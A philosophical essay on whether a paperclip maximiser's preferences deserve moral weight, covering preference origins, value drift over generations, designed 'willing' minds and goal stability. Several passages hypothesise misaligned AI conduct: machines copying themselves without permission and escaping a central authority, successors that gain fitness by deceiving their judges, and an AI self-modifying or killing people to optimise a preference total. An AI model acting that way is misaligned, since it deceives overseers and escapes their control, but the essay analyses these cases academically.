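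Now suppose the government takes the rich man's money and spends it on paperclips that the poorer man badly wants but will never see, with the same utilities as before. Many people would think this worse than giving him the money but much better than letting him torture someone. So the pointlessness of a goal seems to count against satisfying it in a different way from malice. We are less willing to make sacrifices for a pointless goal, though we may still help when we lose nothing by it, as Carlsmith would with the tennis ball, but we would refuse to torture someone for a sadist even if it took no effort.

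This leaves the problem of how to count the environmentalist's wish but not the maximiser's. The natural answer is that wild valleys are worth preserving and paperclips are not worth making. But if the valley is worth preserving, that presumably does not depend on her wanting it preserved, so her preference provides little of the reason to protect it. One could say that her preference gives us an *additional* reason, but only because the valley is worth caring about. That would exclude the paperclips, but it would also require giving up the claim that it makes no difference what a preference is for, and somebody would have to decide which things are worth caring about.

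## Whether it matters where a preference came from

None of the filters in the last section depends on how an agent came to want something. Someone who doesn't want to judge which goals are worth having might try to exclude the maximiser because its goal came from engineers or a programming mistake. To test this idea, we need to compare agents that differ only in where their preference came from.

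Suppose Iris, Hugo and a machine all want as many paperclips as possible to exist, and feel this craving consciously and equally strongly. Iris has always wanted paperclips because of a rare genetic mutation. Hugo preferred toy trains as a small boy, but his parents, who belong to a sect that reveres paperclips, coaxed and praised him until he shared their enthusiasm. Engineers built the machine to want paperclips from the moment they switched it on.

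| | Iris | Hugo | The machine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Somebody else chose the craving | No | Yes | Yes |
| The craving replaced earlier wants | No | Yes | No |
| The agent is a product of evolution | Yes | Yes | No |

If we discount preferences that somebody else chose, Hugo loses as much as the machine, and so do many people who share their parents' religion or support their parents' football team. If we discount preferences that arose by accident, we discount Iris's but not the machine's. Only the last row separates both humans from the machine, so anyone who wants to favour Hugo and Iris has to explain why evolution should matter.

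### The same mind with a different beginning

*The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom and Yudkowsky, 2011) proposes that two beings have the same moral status if they have the same functionality and conscious experience and differ only in how they came into existence. Bostrom and Yudkowsky point out that most people already accept this about humans. Few now think that a child's bloodline or caste affects how much the child matters, and even opponents of human cloning generally accept that a cloned baby would matter as much as any other.

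Origins can still matter through their effects. If a procedure during pregnancy causes a fetus to develop without a brain, the child has a different moral status because the child has no mind. A child who lacked a brain through natural causes would have the same status.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky also allow that creators may have special duties to what they create, as parents do to their children. In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) think that we would probably owe more to AIs we had made than to human strangers. If they are right, the engineers who built a paperclip maximiser may have more reason than anyone else to give it some paperclips.

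However, this principle is about beings, and the argument for the maximiser depends on a principle about preferences. If a hypnotist makes Hugo want to bark like a dog, Hugo matters as much as before, but we might not give this wish the same weight as his others. Likewise, someone could accept that the machine matters as much as Iris and still doubt that its craving should count equally.

### Sweeteners and contraception

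One reason to distrust the preference for paperclips is that it looks like a malfunction, since the maximiser in Bostrom's warning doesn't want what its programmers meant it to want.

But many human wants no longer do what natural selection favoured them for. Our ancestors' taste for sweet things led them to food that was rich in energy, and their sexual desires led to children. People now put sweeteners with almost no calories in their coffee, and they use contraception. They often know why these desires evolved and deliberately prevent that effect. Few people think that a couple's desire for each other counts for less when they use contraception. So the maximiser's preference shouldn't count for less just because it is cut off from its original purpose.

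If a couple have a daughter because they want somebody to take over the farm, and she wants to be a dancer, her wish doesn't matter any less just because it isn't what they had in mind. This example is a reply to the objection that the maximiser's goal goes against what its programmers intended, whereas evolution has no intentions.

A better reply is that we do sometimes override desires that have stopped serving their purpose. In *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, Roger Dearnaley, a scientist and engineer who writes about making AI systems serve human goals, gives the example of our love of sugar and fat. It now causes diabetes and heart disease, and societies respond with warning labels, nagging and social pressure. But he adds that most people want this interference, because they also want to stay alive. Their other desires justify it. Hugo may also have desires that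 his obsession would frustrate, such as a wish for friends, but the maximiser has no other desires.

Even so, a hedonist could accept this whole comparison and say that sweeteners and sex matter only because people enjoy them.

### Whether evolution undermines human values

*A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street, 2006) uses the evolution of human values to argue against moral realism. Street starts from judgements that people make in many cultures, such as that we owe more to our own children than to strangers. Creatures with the opposite values would have left few descendants. If we had evolved to be more like lions, males might often feel they ought to kill offspring that were not their own, and females would not hold it against them. If we had evolved to be more like social insects, we might value our own survival only as far as it helped the community.

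Realists then have to explain how evolution is related to the moral facts. If they say there is no relation, Street replies that we are like people who set out for Bermuda and let the wind and tides steer the boat. Our value judgements could be true, but only by luck. Careful reflection would not fix this, because we can only test our value judgements against other value judgements, and evolution has influenced those too.

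Realists can say instead that evolution favoured ancestors who could recognise moral facts. Street quotes Parfit's suggestion that natural selection may have given us the ability to respond to reasons, as it gave giraffes long necks. She thinks this is a poor scientific explanation. Parents who feel they should look after their children tend to have more surviving descendants whether or not there is any independent fact that they should, so the moral facts add nothing to the explanation.

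Street's own view avoids the problem because it holds that value depends on the attitudes of those who value things, however they came to have them. She also notes that any cause, not only evolution, could raise the same problem if it had shaped our values extensively enough. A team of engineers who chose all of a machine's values would be such a cause.

It is less clear whether her argument undermines human values, the maximiser's, or both. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, explain this kind of argument with an example inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that somebody gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief might still be true, but you no longer have any justification for it.

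A maximiser that believed paperclips were objectively valuable would be in much the same position if it learned how its engineers had programmed it. But Carlsmith's mobile factory needn't hold any such belief. If its desire for paperclips involves no belief about value, there is nothing to debunk, just as there is nothing to debunk in a person's liking for sweet coffee.

If moral facts are independent of anyone's attitudes and evolution has nothing to do with them, humans lose their justification for their moral beliefs, and so does any maximiser that has such beliefs. If Street is right that value depends on attitudes, both can keep their values. Only a realist who accepts Parfit's suggestion can treat them differently, by saying that evolution gave humans some ability to recognise reasons, while the engineers gave the machine only a goal. Even this argument does not rank Iris's craving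 above the machine's, because hers came from a copying error that natural selection never favoured.

Dale and Saad show that origins can matter even if value depends on attitudes. Suppose that what is right is whatever people would favour if they were fully informed and had reflected. Somebody who thinks it is always wrong to waste food might abandon this view on learning why humans evolved to hold it. Evidence about the view's origin would then also be evidence that the view was wrong by the person's own standards. Hugo might similarly lose interest in paperclips if he learned how his parents had influenced him, but the maximiser would not lose interest on learning about its engineers.

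Debunking arguments might even support counting the maximiser's preferences. Dale and Saad imagine that people want to exclude digital minds' preferences because of a bias that evolved to suit the kinds of cooperation available to our ancestors. If so, we should trust that urge less. But we may also have evolved to see a fellow creature in anything that seems to want something, in which case we should be just as wary of our urge to include those preferences.

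### Dearnaley's argument against giving weight to constructed minds

Dearnaley thinks this second urge is the dangerous one. He regards an AI as a tool, and tools as part of what the biologist Richard Dawkins called a species' extended phenotype, just as a dam is part of a beaver's. Natural selection shapes dam-building to benefit the beaver, and the dam has no interests of its own.

In his view, fairness and moral concern are strategies that evolved for dealing with other evolved beings, which have their own drives to survive and look after themselves. We can't make them want what we want, so we do best by forming alliances in which each side takes the other's interests into account. But when we build a mind, we can choose what it wants. He therefore calls it a category error to give moral weight to a constructed mind, and compares it to trying to drink from a mirage.

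Dearnaley thinks it would make sense to give artificial intelligences moral weight if we somehow bred them in the physical world and they evolved drives of their own. He thinks the same of an upload, a copy of a human mind that runs on a computer. So he doesn't think moral weight depends on whether a mind runs on silicon. He doesn't think it depends on consciousness either, because evolution "only cares about their responses to your actions".

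He insists that this is practical advice, not a claim about what is morally right. When he says we should not give AIs moral weight, he means that doing so is maladaptive, like eating too much sugar. If we gave rights to very capable AIs that did not share our goals, they could gain enough power to wipe us out, so anyone who wants to avoid that has a reason to take his advice.

The advice also depends on how capable the AIs are. While they are much less capable than humans, he thinks how we treat them makes little difference from an evolutionary point of view. Once they are about as capable as we are, he thinks we should make them share our goals if we can. If we can't, he allows that it may be reasonable to treat them as allies and respect the rights they want. He thinks an alliance with much more capable AIs would be unsafe, because they would manipulate us and at best we would become their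 domesticated animals. In reply to comments, he makes an exception: if we had far more capable AIs that did share our goals and could police the others, it might make sense to give the others moral weight too.

Several commenters disagreed with him. One pointed out that most people have no say in how companies build AIs, so how to treat the AIs that already exist is a separate question. This objection is particularly good in the maximiser's case. The engineers could perhaps have made it want something else, but that doesn't help anyone who has to deal with it now.

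The same commenter held that a sentient being's suffering matters whatever evolution would favour, and accused Dearnaley of presenting a moral claim as neutral advice. Dearnaley answered that "if you do this, everyone will die" is a factual claim, and that he leaves readers to decide whether they mind. The commenter also thought Dearnaley was offering a false choice, since we could store a dangerous AI until we knew how to look after it safely. The commenter added that most people don't think respecting somebody's rights requires accepting a serious risk of death. Dearnaley did not object to storing the AI.

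Uploads are a harder problem for Dearnaley, who thinks they deserve moral weight. The commenter noted that uploads could copy themselves as easily as AIs can, so giving every copy an equal vote would be just as disastrous. Dearnaley agreed that copying would be a problem for both. We might also be able to edit an upload's motives to make it serve us, but he says this would be brainwashing someone into slavery. So his reason for giving uploads moral weight can't simply be that we are unable to control what they want.

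His other reason is that any of us might become an upload one day, so we all benefit from a rule that protects them. But the commenter asked about an emulated human who was an entirely new person and had never had a biological body. This person might think and feel exactly as an upload does. Protecting only the upload would then mean treating two identical minds differently because of their histories, which Bostrom and Yudkowsky's principle rules out.

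I think Dearnaley's argument gives us a good reason not to build a maximiser, and not to give it much power if somebody else builds one. But this reason depends on how dangerous the maximiser is, not on whether it evolved. If Hugo raised an army and began melting down bridges, we would have to stop him too, but we wouldn't conclude that his wishes had never counted. If the maximiser were harmless, the only argument left would be that moral concern evolved to help us deal with allies. That doesn't show that caring about anyone else is a mistake, just as the fact that sex evolved for reproduction doesn't show that contraception is a mistake.

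### Adaptive preferences and manipulation

We might also distrust the machine's preference because somebody chose it, perhaps for their own benefit. Philosophers have similar worries about some human preferences. Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, wrote about adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting what they want to what they can get. His model was the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. A woman whose society does not let girls go to school may likewise stop wanting an education. If we count only what she wants now, keeping her out of school seems to do her no harm.

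One way to check for an adaptive preference is to ask what the agent would want if it had more options. The fox might well want the grapes again if he found a ladder. But the maximiser hasn't reduced its wants to fit its circumstances. It wants far more paperclips than anyone could give it, and would still want them if we offered it everything else.

Cases of manipulation resemble the paperclip maximiser's more closely. The philosopher Alfred Mele imagines two colleagues, Ann, who has freely devoted her life to philosophy, and Beth, who has other interests. Their dean wants Beth to work as hard as Ann, so he hires brainwashers to give her values just like Ann's. Mele thinks that Ann is autonomous when she acts on these values and Beth is not, because the brainwashers bypassed Beth's ability to control her own values.

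Beth's case suggests that origins can matter even when two people's present desires are the same. But the brainwashers wronged her partly by destroying values she already had, and the machine had no earlier values for the engineers to destroy. A person's wishes can also count even if she lacks autonomy. If Beth now longs to finish a philosophy book, her friends have some reason to help her, as well as a reason to offer to undo the brainwashing.

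### Minds designed to be willing

Engineers could avoid Beth's problem by making an agent that wants what they want from the start. In Douglas Adams's science fiction, diners meet a cow that wants to be eaten and can say so. Dearnaley thinks an AI that fully shared our goals would be morally equivalent to this cow, since it would value only our well-being and would refuse moral weight if we offered it. He concedes that this feels exploitative to us, and suggests it feels that way because no such animal could evolve.

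In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) examine whether designing a mind to be willing makes using it acceptable. They imagine Emma, a digital mind that a company creates from brain scans of thousands of volunteers. Before letting customers use her, the company tests her and adjusts her goals for about ten million subjective years, which take just under two years of ordinary time. Bradley and Saad list ten ways the company plausibly wrongs her, including deception, brainwashing, confinement and exploitation.

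The company might try to avoid these wrongs by making Emma glad to accept her treatment. Bradley and Saad discuss two thought experiments that seem to support this approach. Petersen's "Person-o-matic" makes artificial people to order, and he argues that it would be permissible to order people who want above all else to serve us. Schwitzgebel and Garza's Sun Probe is a conscious scientific instrument that longs to plunge into the sun and send back data. It knows that its makers gave it this longing, and it is delighted.

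Bradley and Saad reply that the company can't create Emma with the right values from the start. It has to train her, so it would wrong her long before she was willing. Asking for her consent doesn't solve this, because she can't consent in advance to the process that produces her consent, and the company deceives her too much for her consent to be informed. They also have doubts about the Sun Probe, whose willingness to die for its mission would show a lack of self-respect if the mission were trivial. Its makers may also wrong it if they give it no chance to reflect on its values and change them.

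Others object to designing such minds at all. Pruss (2026) argues that we have no right to impose a purpose on a person's life, even the purpose of living freely. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *New Paper in Draft*, discusses Klara, the artificial companion in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, who would gladly die to make a human girl's life slightly better. In the paper itself, *Against Designing "Safe" and "Aligned" AI Persons (Even If They're Happy)*, he argues that people with proper self-respect would not reliably put others' goals ahead of their own interests, so we generally should not design artificial people who do.

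These are mainly arguments about what we may create, and they don't show that a designed preference counts for less once somebody has it. If the Sun Probe is already on its way, its makers may have wronged it, but dragging it back against its will would not put that right. Someone who applies the objection about trivial missions to a maximiser that would melt itself down for one more paperclip is judging that paperclips are trivial. That judgement is about what the maximiser wants, not where the preference came from.

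The talking cow that wants to be eaten gives us one good reason to be suspicious of preferences made to order. The diners benefit from what the cow wants. If its willingness settled the matter, people could justify almost any kind of exploitation by first creating a victim who wanted it. The typical paperclip maximiser is different, because nobody else wants what it wants and its makers would be horrified if it succeeded.

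A paperclip company might build a maximiser in the hope that other people would feel obliged to buy paperclips for it. We should try to stop the company from profiting, but it would be odd to hold the scheme against the maximiser. If parents had children only to claim an allowance, we might change the rules about the allowance, but we would still make sure the children had enough to eat.

A preference's history matters more when creating it meant removing another one. When the company first tells Emma what she is, she says she would rather leave its research centre. Suppose it then edits her until she wants only to stay there and make paperclips. Giving her all the paperclips she wants would do nothing for her earlier wish to leave. Iris and the machine had no such earlier wish. Hugo once wanted a train set, but hardly anyone would say that we should now satisfy that wish and ignore his wish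 for paperclips.

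## Mutation and drift of values over generations

Hugo's parents set out to change what he wanted. Values also change from one generation to the next without anyone planning it, and this gradual value drift is the basis of another argument for counting the maximiser's preferences.

We want some things our great-grandparents would have disliked, and our great-grandchildren will presumably want some things we would dislike. Hardly anyone thinks our great-grandchildren's preferences will therefore count for less than ours. But these differences accumulate. If each generation keeps 95% of the values it inherits and replaces the rest, the share of our values that survives after *n* generations is 0.95ⁿ, which is about 60% after ten generations, 8% after 50 and 0.6% after 100. By then our descendants might want almost anything, and some might want only paperclips. If each generation's preferences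 count as much as its parents' did, the preferences of these descendants count as much as ours, and so should those of an unrelated machine that wants paperclips just as strongly.

The 95% figure doesn't guarantee this much change. Suppose human biology permanently fixes 40% of our values, and each generation keeps eleven-twelfths of the rest. Each generation still keeps 95% of its parents' values (40% plus 55%), but the overlap with ours never falls below 40%. But biology may not stay fixed if people start to edit their children's genes. And paperclip-loving descendants only have to be possible for the argument to work, because it is about whether their preferences would count, not how likely they are to exist.

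### The heap of sand

The argument has the same form as the sorites paradox. Removing one grain of sand from a heap always seems to leave a heap, so if we kept going, we would have to call the last grain a heap. This reasoning is wrong, though philosophers disagree about why. So even if each step between generations is small, it doesn't follow that the hundredth generation counts as much as ours.

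We can resist the conclusion without drawing a sharp line between generations. Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, assumes that when a morally important fact holds to a lesser degree, we can more plausibly claim that it matters less, and in extreme cases not at all. In his example, most of us think we have special duties to our relatives, but we might have weaker ones to remote cousins and none to extremely remote ones, even though no particular cousin marks the point where the duty ends.

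If our descendants' preferences count because our descendants resemble us, their weight could fade as the resemblance does, from 95% for our children to 0.6% for the hundredth generation. By the same rule, though, if a foreigner alive today shared only half our values, even her wish to be rid of a toothache would get half weight. We could avoid this by giving full weight to the wishes she shares with us and none to the others. But then we would count other people's preferences only when they agreed with our own.

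I doubt that we count our children's preferences because they resemble ours. The farmers' daughter's wish to dance counts because she wants it, not because she agrees with her parents about 95% of other things. But if that is the reason, the argument doesn't need the hundred generations. The principle that anyone who wants something counts would already cover the maximiser, and people who reject that principle have no reason to accept it for the hundredth generation.

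The story about drift is therefore better as a test than as a proof. Many people would promise to respect their descendants' wishes, whatever those turned out to be, and they would then have to explain why a machine with the same wishes is different. Ancestry, the obvious explanation, is weak because we inherit on average only about a thousandth of our genes from any one ancestor ten generations back, and because adopted children's preferences count as much as anyone's.

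### Reflection and accident

Another reply is that human values mostly change for reasons, whereas a desire for nothing but paperclips could only come from an accident. One population in the distant future might come to care greatly about insects after finding good evidence that they suffer. Another might come to care only about paperclips because of a preference mutation, caused by a fault in its gene-editing equipment. We might well care about insects too if we saw the evidence. In that case the insect lovers want what we would want on reflection, so helping them, unlike helping the paperclip lovers, also satisfies our own idealised preferences.

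This is a good reason to welcome one change and try to prevent the other. But it doesn't show that the paperclip lovers' preferences would count for less once they existed, just as the mutation that made Iris love paperclips didn't make her craving count for less than Hugo's.

Values can also drift a long way even if each generation makes only changes it endorses on reflection. Suppose one generation, after careful thought, approves a drug for people disabled by grief. The next approves it for ordinary grief, and a later one sees no point in forming attachments strong enough to cause grief. Each generation endorses its own change, but the people who approved the original drug, thinking just as carefully, might be appalled by the result.

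A moral realist can hope that reflection leads towards the truth, so that different generations will tend to converge. Carlsmith's *An even deeper atheism* describes a much less hopeful view. People can correct false beliefs about the world when their predictions fail. Yudkowsky thinks nothing similar corrects a final goal, so an AI that resolves the conflicts among its values could settle on any of a huge number of coherent sets. Carlsmith asks why this wouldn't also apply to humans. We too have messy, conflicting values, and if there are no moral facts, the result of our reflection may depend heavily on where we happened to start.

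### Descendants and strangers as paperclippers

The economist Robin Hanson thinks that common arguments for fearing the values of AI apply equally to our own descendants. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), he responds to a book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. In Hanson's summary, they argue that we can't predict what a mind will eventually want from how its makers trained it, that most of the things a powerful AI could want would lead it to kill us, and that joyful minds are so rare that future AIs will probably not be joyful. Hanson objects that this argument "proves way too much", because culture and natural selection will change our descendants too. If we divide future beings into a small "us" and a large, changed "them", the same reasoning implies that they will kill us and then live joyless lives.

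Some people reply that AI might change faster than humans do. Hanson thinks human culture will also change values quickly, and he doesn't see why calendar years should matter rather than how much happens to the creatures involved. Others reply that human desires are less pliable than an AI's, but he thinks culture makes ours quite pliable. He doubts the premises of the argument, so he isn't recommending that we fear our grandchildren. He thinks joy may be common, training tells us at least something about what a mind will want, and people may have a long time in which they can still respond to what AIs do.

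Two readers of Hanson's essay disagreed about how predictable such changes are. Falk Lieder thought anyone who understood evolution could have predicted a taste for artificial sweeteners, because we evolved to detect sugar with limited precision and sweeteners closely imitate it. Erich Grunewald answered that nobody could have predicted poetry, chess or monasticism in this way.

A commenter on *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* suggests understanding drift in detail before allowing much of it. The commenter admits that people might never make progress and so stifle the future permanently. But if a billion years lie ahead, the commenter thinks we can spend much longer than a decade studying the problem before we let evolution proceed.

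Carlsmith extends the worry from descendants to people alive now. According to Yudkowsky, human value is fragile, so a very powerful machine that pursued a slightly wrong version of it would create an almost worthless future. If the machine's version left out boredom, for example, it might repeat a single ideal experience for ever. But some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with a future like that. If they still felt that way after reflection, they would in effect be paperclip maximisers from Yudkowsky's point of view.

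Two rankings can agree about all the familiar options and disagree completely about the best possible one. Carlsmith illustrates this with an analogy from the blogger Scott Alexander. On part of the San Francisco Bay Area's rail network, every train stops at the same stations, so it doesn't matter which line you take. Then the lines separate, and one train ends up in Richmond while another ends up in Warm Springs. Similarly, people who want to maximise happiness and people who want only to minimise suffering both support giving to charity today. With unlimited power, the first group would fill the universe with bliss and the second might prefer to leave it empty. Even people who want to maximise happiness might disagree about which experience is the happiest.

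Taken to its limit, this reasoning implies that you should distrust even your future self, whose values might shift slightly after reading a book or falling in love. Only your present self would be fit to control the universe. Carlsmith calls this a deeper atheism because someone who reasons this way trusts other people no more than an atheist trusts God. He doesn't accept it, and thinks many humans would create a much better future than one full of paperclips. In his view, much of the problem comes from imagining that one agent will have total power. People have never all shared the same values, and we live together partly because nobody can impose their own on everyone else.

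He also notes that others may matter as moral patients even if we can't trust them with the future. Fear of drift therefore doesn't by itself show that the maximiser's preferences should count for less. We could count the hundredth generation's preferences equally and still have good reasons not to want that generation to rule ours.

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay questioned even this fear. If adding powerful agents with different values to the world harms us, ordinary population growth should harm us too, because every new person reduces our share of power. Yet the commenter doubted that we would be better off, even selfishly, with 800 million people on Earth rather than eight billion. The comparison assumes that the newcomers live among us peacefully, and the commenter accepted that it could fail if AIs were warlike or formed a coalition against humans.

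Matthew Barnett argues that AIs with preferences of their own may do no worse than humans by utilitarian standards, and he has compared AI with generational change. One critic replied that future humans will share much more of our background than such AIs would, so their values will probably be closer to ours. This could be true even if our values are not innate, because the same values might suit many human cultures but not a society of machines. Barnett suggested that anyone very worried about drift should try to keep the present generation alive. The critic saw no reason to favour people alive now over future people whose values are closer to one's own, and thought spreading one's values would make more sense.

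The critic's point about shared background is plausible, but it concerns how much of what we want will exist in the future. It gives us a reason to prefer human descendants as our successors, but no reason to think an unrelated agent's preferences have less moral weight.

### Whether the maximiser's goal would mutate

If drift could turn people into paperclip lovers, it might also turn a paperclip maximiser into something else. In *Is a paperclipper better than nothing?*, a 2013 LessWrong discussion, one participant expected the maximiser to spread so far that its parts would have to make some decisions on their own. Over aeons, mutations would change what the parts wanted. The maximiser would try to prevent this, but it would also want to make paperclips quickly and avoid extinction, and those aims could conflict with keeping its values stable.

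Another participant replied that properly stored digital data doesn't mutate. A computer can calculate a short fingerprint of any file, called a cryptographic hash, which almost certainly changes if even one character of the file does. If the maximiser keeps a 256-bit hash of its goal, a randomly corrupted copy has a 1 in 2²⁵⁶ chance of matching it, or about 10⁻⁷⁷. Even if a trillion trillion copies were corrupted every second for ten billion years, the expected number that passed the check would be about 3 × 10⁻³⁶. When a copy fails, the machine can replace it from a backup.

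A sceptic suggested that the maximiser might neglect cryptography because making paperclips seemed more urgent. But it would need cryptography mainly to guard against opponents. Error-correcting codes are enough for accidents, and a participant pointed out that nobody can build very advanced computers without them. Hard drives and DVDs already use some of their space for them. The simplest kind stores everything three times and takes a majority vote. If each copy of a bit is independently wrong one time in a million, the vote will be wrong only about three times in a trillion.

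The maximiser also has a strong incentive to use these methods, because losing its goal would mean fewer paperclips. In the grief example, each generation looked only one step ahead. A participant in the 2013 discussion argued that the maximiser would look further and refuse any change that would lead to another it did not want.

These methods protect the written goal better than they protect the machine's behaviour. A fault could disable the checking equipment. Or the maximiser could keep a perfect copy of its goal but redesign its vision system and start counting staples as paperclips. A very capable maximiser would watch for such mistakes, so its goal would probably be much more stable than ours, but a few failures might still be enough to change its machines.

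### Selection among copies

Suppose one machine in a billion has a fault that makes it copy itself 1% faster than the others, and its copies inherit the fault. After *t* generations, the ratio of faulty machines to normal ones is 10⁻⁹ × 1.01ᵗ. It reaches one after

*t* = ln(10⁹) / ln(1.01) ≈ 2,080 generations.

The table gives the number of generations to parity for other starting shares and advantages.

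| Faulty machines at the start | 0.1% faster | 1% faster | 10% faster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One in a million | 13,800 | 1,390 | 145 |
| One in a billion | 20,700 | 2,080 | 217 |
| One in a trillion | 27,600 | 2,780 | 290 |

Making faults a thousand times rarer lengthens the time to parity by only a third or a half, so rarity gives little protection once a faster variant exists. But the calculation assumes that one exists. If variants could arise only from random errors that slipped past a 256-bit check, they would almost certainly never appear. They are more likely to come from disabled checks, bad redesigns or deliberate experiments.

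Faster copying also doesn't have to replace the original goal. A patient maximiser would spend a long time building factories before it made many paperclips, because the extra factories would let it make more paperclips later. During that time, a machine that wanted only to copy itself would have little advantage over it. When it was time to turn the factories into paperclips, the machines that wanted paperclips would melt themselves down, and any that wanted only to survive and copy themselves would be left.

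In *Let's make paperclips!*, Arun thinks the result depends on whether a central authority enforces paperclip production. Without one, a machine might put slightly more energy into copying itself and slightly less into making paperclips. Another might save material by making smaller paperclips. Their descendants would gradually take over, and paperclip-making could become vestigial, lasting for a while after it stops being useful to the machines. Arun compares this with human history, in which creatures that evolved to reproduce also developed friendship, science and music.

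With a central authority, the machines would be more like the cells of one body, but some would still go rogue, as cells do in cancer. The authority would destroy many of them and tolerate others if removing them would take more resources than leaving them alone. Arun imagines a small ecosystem of rogue machines that survive by being hard to find, and notes that some viruses may have begun as genetic material that escaped from cells. A participant in the 2013 discussion also compared selfish parts of a maximiser to cancer.

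The authority doesn't need to catch every rogue. Suppose rogues copy themselves 1% faster than normal machines, but the authority destroys 2% of them in each generation. Their numbers relative to the rest are then multiplied by 1.01 × 0.98, or about 0.99, per generation, so each rogue lineage slowly dies out. If one new copy in a million goes rogue, the rogue share settles at about one machine in 10,000, which would hardly affect the number of paperclips.

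A reader responding to Hanson quoted the philosopher Maarten Boudry, who thinks an animal is domesticated as long as humans control its reproduction. Dogs, for example, evolved to be friendly because people controlled which ones bred. A maximiser that decided which machines to copy would keep them domesticated, but they would be feral if they started to copy themselves without permission.

Feral machines might care about more than copying themselves. In a talk about competition between AIs, Millidge (2025) pointed out that plankton compete intensely in a fairly uniform ocean yet remain very diverse. He also thinks kindness, friendship and anger at cheats evolved through competition, because groups that cooperate can beat individuals who don't. But cooperation requires conditions such as roughly equal power, repeated dealings and something to gain from trade. He notes that an AI obsessed with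 paperclips and one obsessed with staplers would have fewer opportunities to trade than humans, who want many different things. A maximiser's descendants might therefore eventually develop some values we would recognise, but their starting conditions would be unpromising.

### Machines that design their successors

The 1% calculation treats variants as copies with small faults, but a machine that designs its own successor could produce something completely different in a single generation. Harris (2026) compares this kind of self-design with ordinary evolution in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*.

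Harris begins with a standard model from biology. Let *xₘ* be the share of the population with design *m*, and let *fₘ* be the fitness of that design, which is the rate at which it reproduces. *Qₙₘ* is the probability that a parent with design *m* has offspring with design *n*. The share with design *n* in the next generation is

*xₙ*′ = Σₘ *Qₙₘ* *fₘ* *xₘ* / ⟨*f*⟩,

where ⟨*f*⟩ is the average fitness. If there are no mutations, average fitness can never fall, because in each generation it rises by the variance in fitness divided by the average. With frequent mutations, even the design that reproduces fastest may lose. If most of its offspring are slightly wrong, and slightly wrong versions barely work, a slower design that tolerates errors can outlast it. Experiments with viruses have confirmed this.

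For AIs, Harris replaces random mutation with a branching tree of possible designs, in which no lineage returns to an earlier design. Each AI determines what its successors are like, and humans control fitness by deciding how much computing power each AI's descendants get. In this model, average fitness can fall indefinitely, for example if there is only one line of machines and each designs a slightly worse successor.

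Harris proves a more reassuring result for populations that meet a condition he calls locking. Every machine must have at least some fixed chance, however small, of producing a copy that will only ever produce identical copies of itself. If fitness also has an upper limit, average fitness converges to the highest level that the machines can reach or approach, and locked copies take over the population.

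A maximiser could take the role Harris gives to humans and allocate steel and energy according to how many paperclips each machine makes. Locked copies of very productive machines would then take over. But Harris stresses that fitness determines what spreads, not usefulness to whoever is in charge. In one version of his model, fitness is the sum of contributions from real ability and from deceiving the people who judge it. Under locking, both rise to their highest reachable levels. A maximiser would therefore do better to count the paperclips itself than to rely on its factories' reports, because it could otherwise end up with factories that were very good at both making paperclips and exaggerating how many they had made.

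If no central authority allocates resources, a machine's fitness is how fast it copies itself, and locking preserves the fastest copiers whether or not they want paperclips. This supports Arun's view that enforcement matters, but the model is very simple. It leaves out communication, alliances and conflict between AIs, and the AIs in it can't change how they design their successors in response to what others do. A maximiser's loyal machines would presumably notice the rogues and fight back.

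### Whose preference counts after a change

Suppose a maximiser pays a steelworks to make paperclips and asks the owner to ignore any later request for something else. A mutation then gets past the maximiser's checks. The maximiser starts to want only staples and asks the owner to make them instead. If preferences count, the owner needs to know whether to satisfy the earlier preference or the later one.

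Parfit describes a similar case, in which a nineteenth-century Russian will inherit large estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. Then he makes her promise not to consent, even if he asks her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think that he has ceased to exist. In middle age he changes his mind and asks her to revoke the document.

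The wife may think that she made her promise to a young man who no longer exists, and that her husband cannot release her from it. Parfit distinguishes this from the case of a smoker who asks a friend to promise not to hand over cigarettes. The friend can ignore the smoker's later pleas because addiction clouds judgement, but the middle-aged Russian is in his right mind. Parfit thinks direct links of memory, intention and character are part of what matters in a person's survival, and these links can be stronger or weaker. When they are weak enough, he thinks it can be more accurate to talk about an earlier and a later self than about one unchanged person.

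Beck (1989) objects in *Parfit and the Russians* that Parfit applies his principles inconsistently. If the young man and the middle-aged man are different selves, and nobody can bind another self by a promise, the young man had no right to give away land that his later self would inherit. The wife has also changed, so by the same reasoning her earlier self's promise may no longer bind her. The middle-aged man has lost his ideals but presumably not all his memories and character traits, so he may still have some power to release her from it.

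The maximiser seems to be an even clearer case of a new self than the Russian, because it has lost its only final goal. But it may keep all its memories and skills, so Beck's last point applies to it too. The owner of the steelworks can also ask whether a preference still counts after the agent has stopped having it, a question that doesn't depend on identity. Hugo's boyhood wish for a train set seems to have lapsed, probably because he wanted to play with it only while he enjoyed trains. The young Russian wanted the peasants to have the land even if he stopped caring about them. The original maximiser also wanted paperclips to exist whether or not it went on wanting them. So anyone who thinks a dead man's wishes about his fortune still count should be reluctant to say that the maximiser's wish for paperclips lapsed with the mutation.

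Changes in who exists cause a similar problem for preference utilitarianism in general. Wei Dai's *The Preference Utilitarian's Time Inconsistency Problem* asks whose preferences a very powerful AI should add up. Suppose it counts everyone who ever exists. Ten people are alive, and each gets six out of a possible ten units of satisfaction, for a total of 60. The AI could kill them all and create ten new people who want the world to be exactly as it is. Each new person would get all ten units, so the total would be 100 even if the dead got none.

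The AI could instead count only people who are alive when it makes each decision. That removes the incentive to replace them, but the AI can predict that it will later serve different people with different wishes. It would satisfy its present standard better by modifying itself now to serve today's people for ever. One commenter replied that only a badly programmed AI would do this, because a standard that changes over time differs from one frozen at today's date. If the AI did freeze its standard, the preferences of the people alive on that date would shape the whole future.

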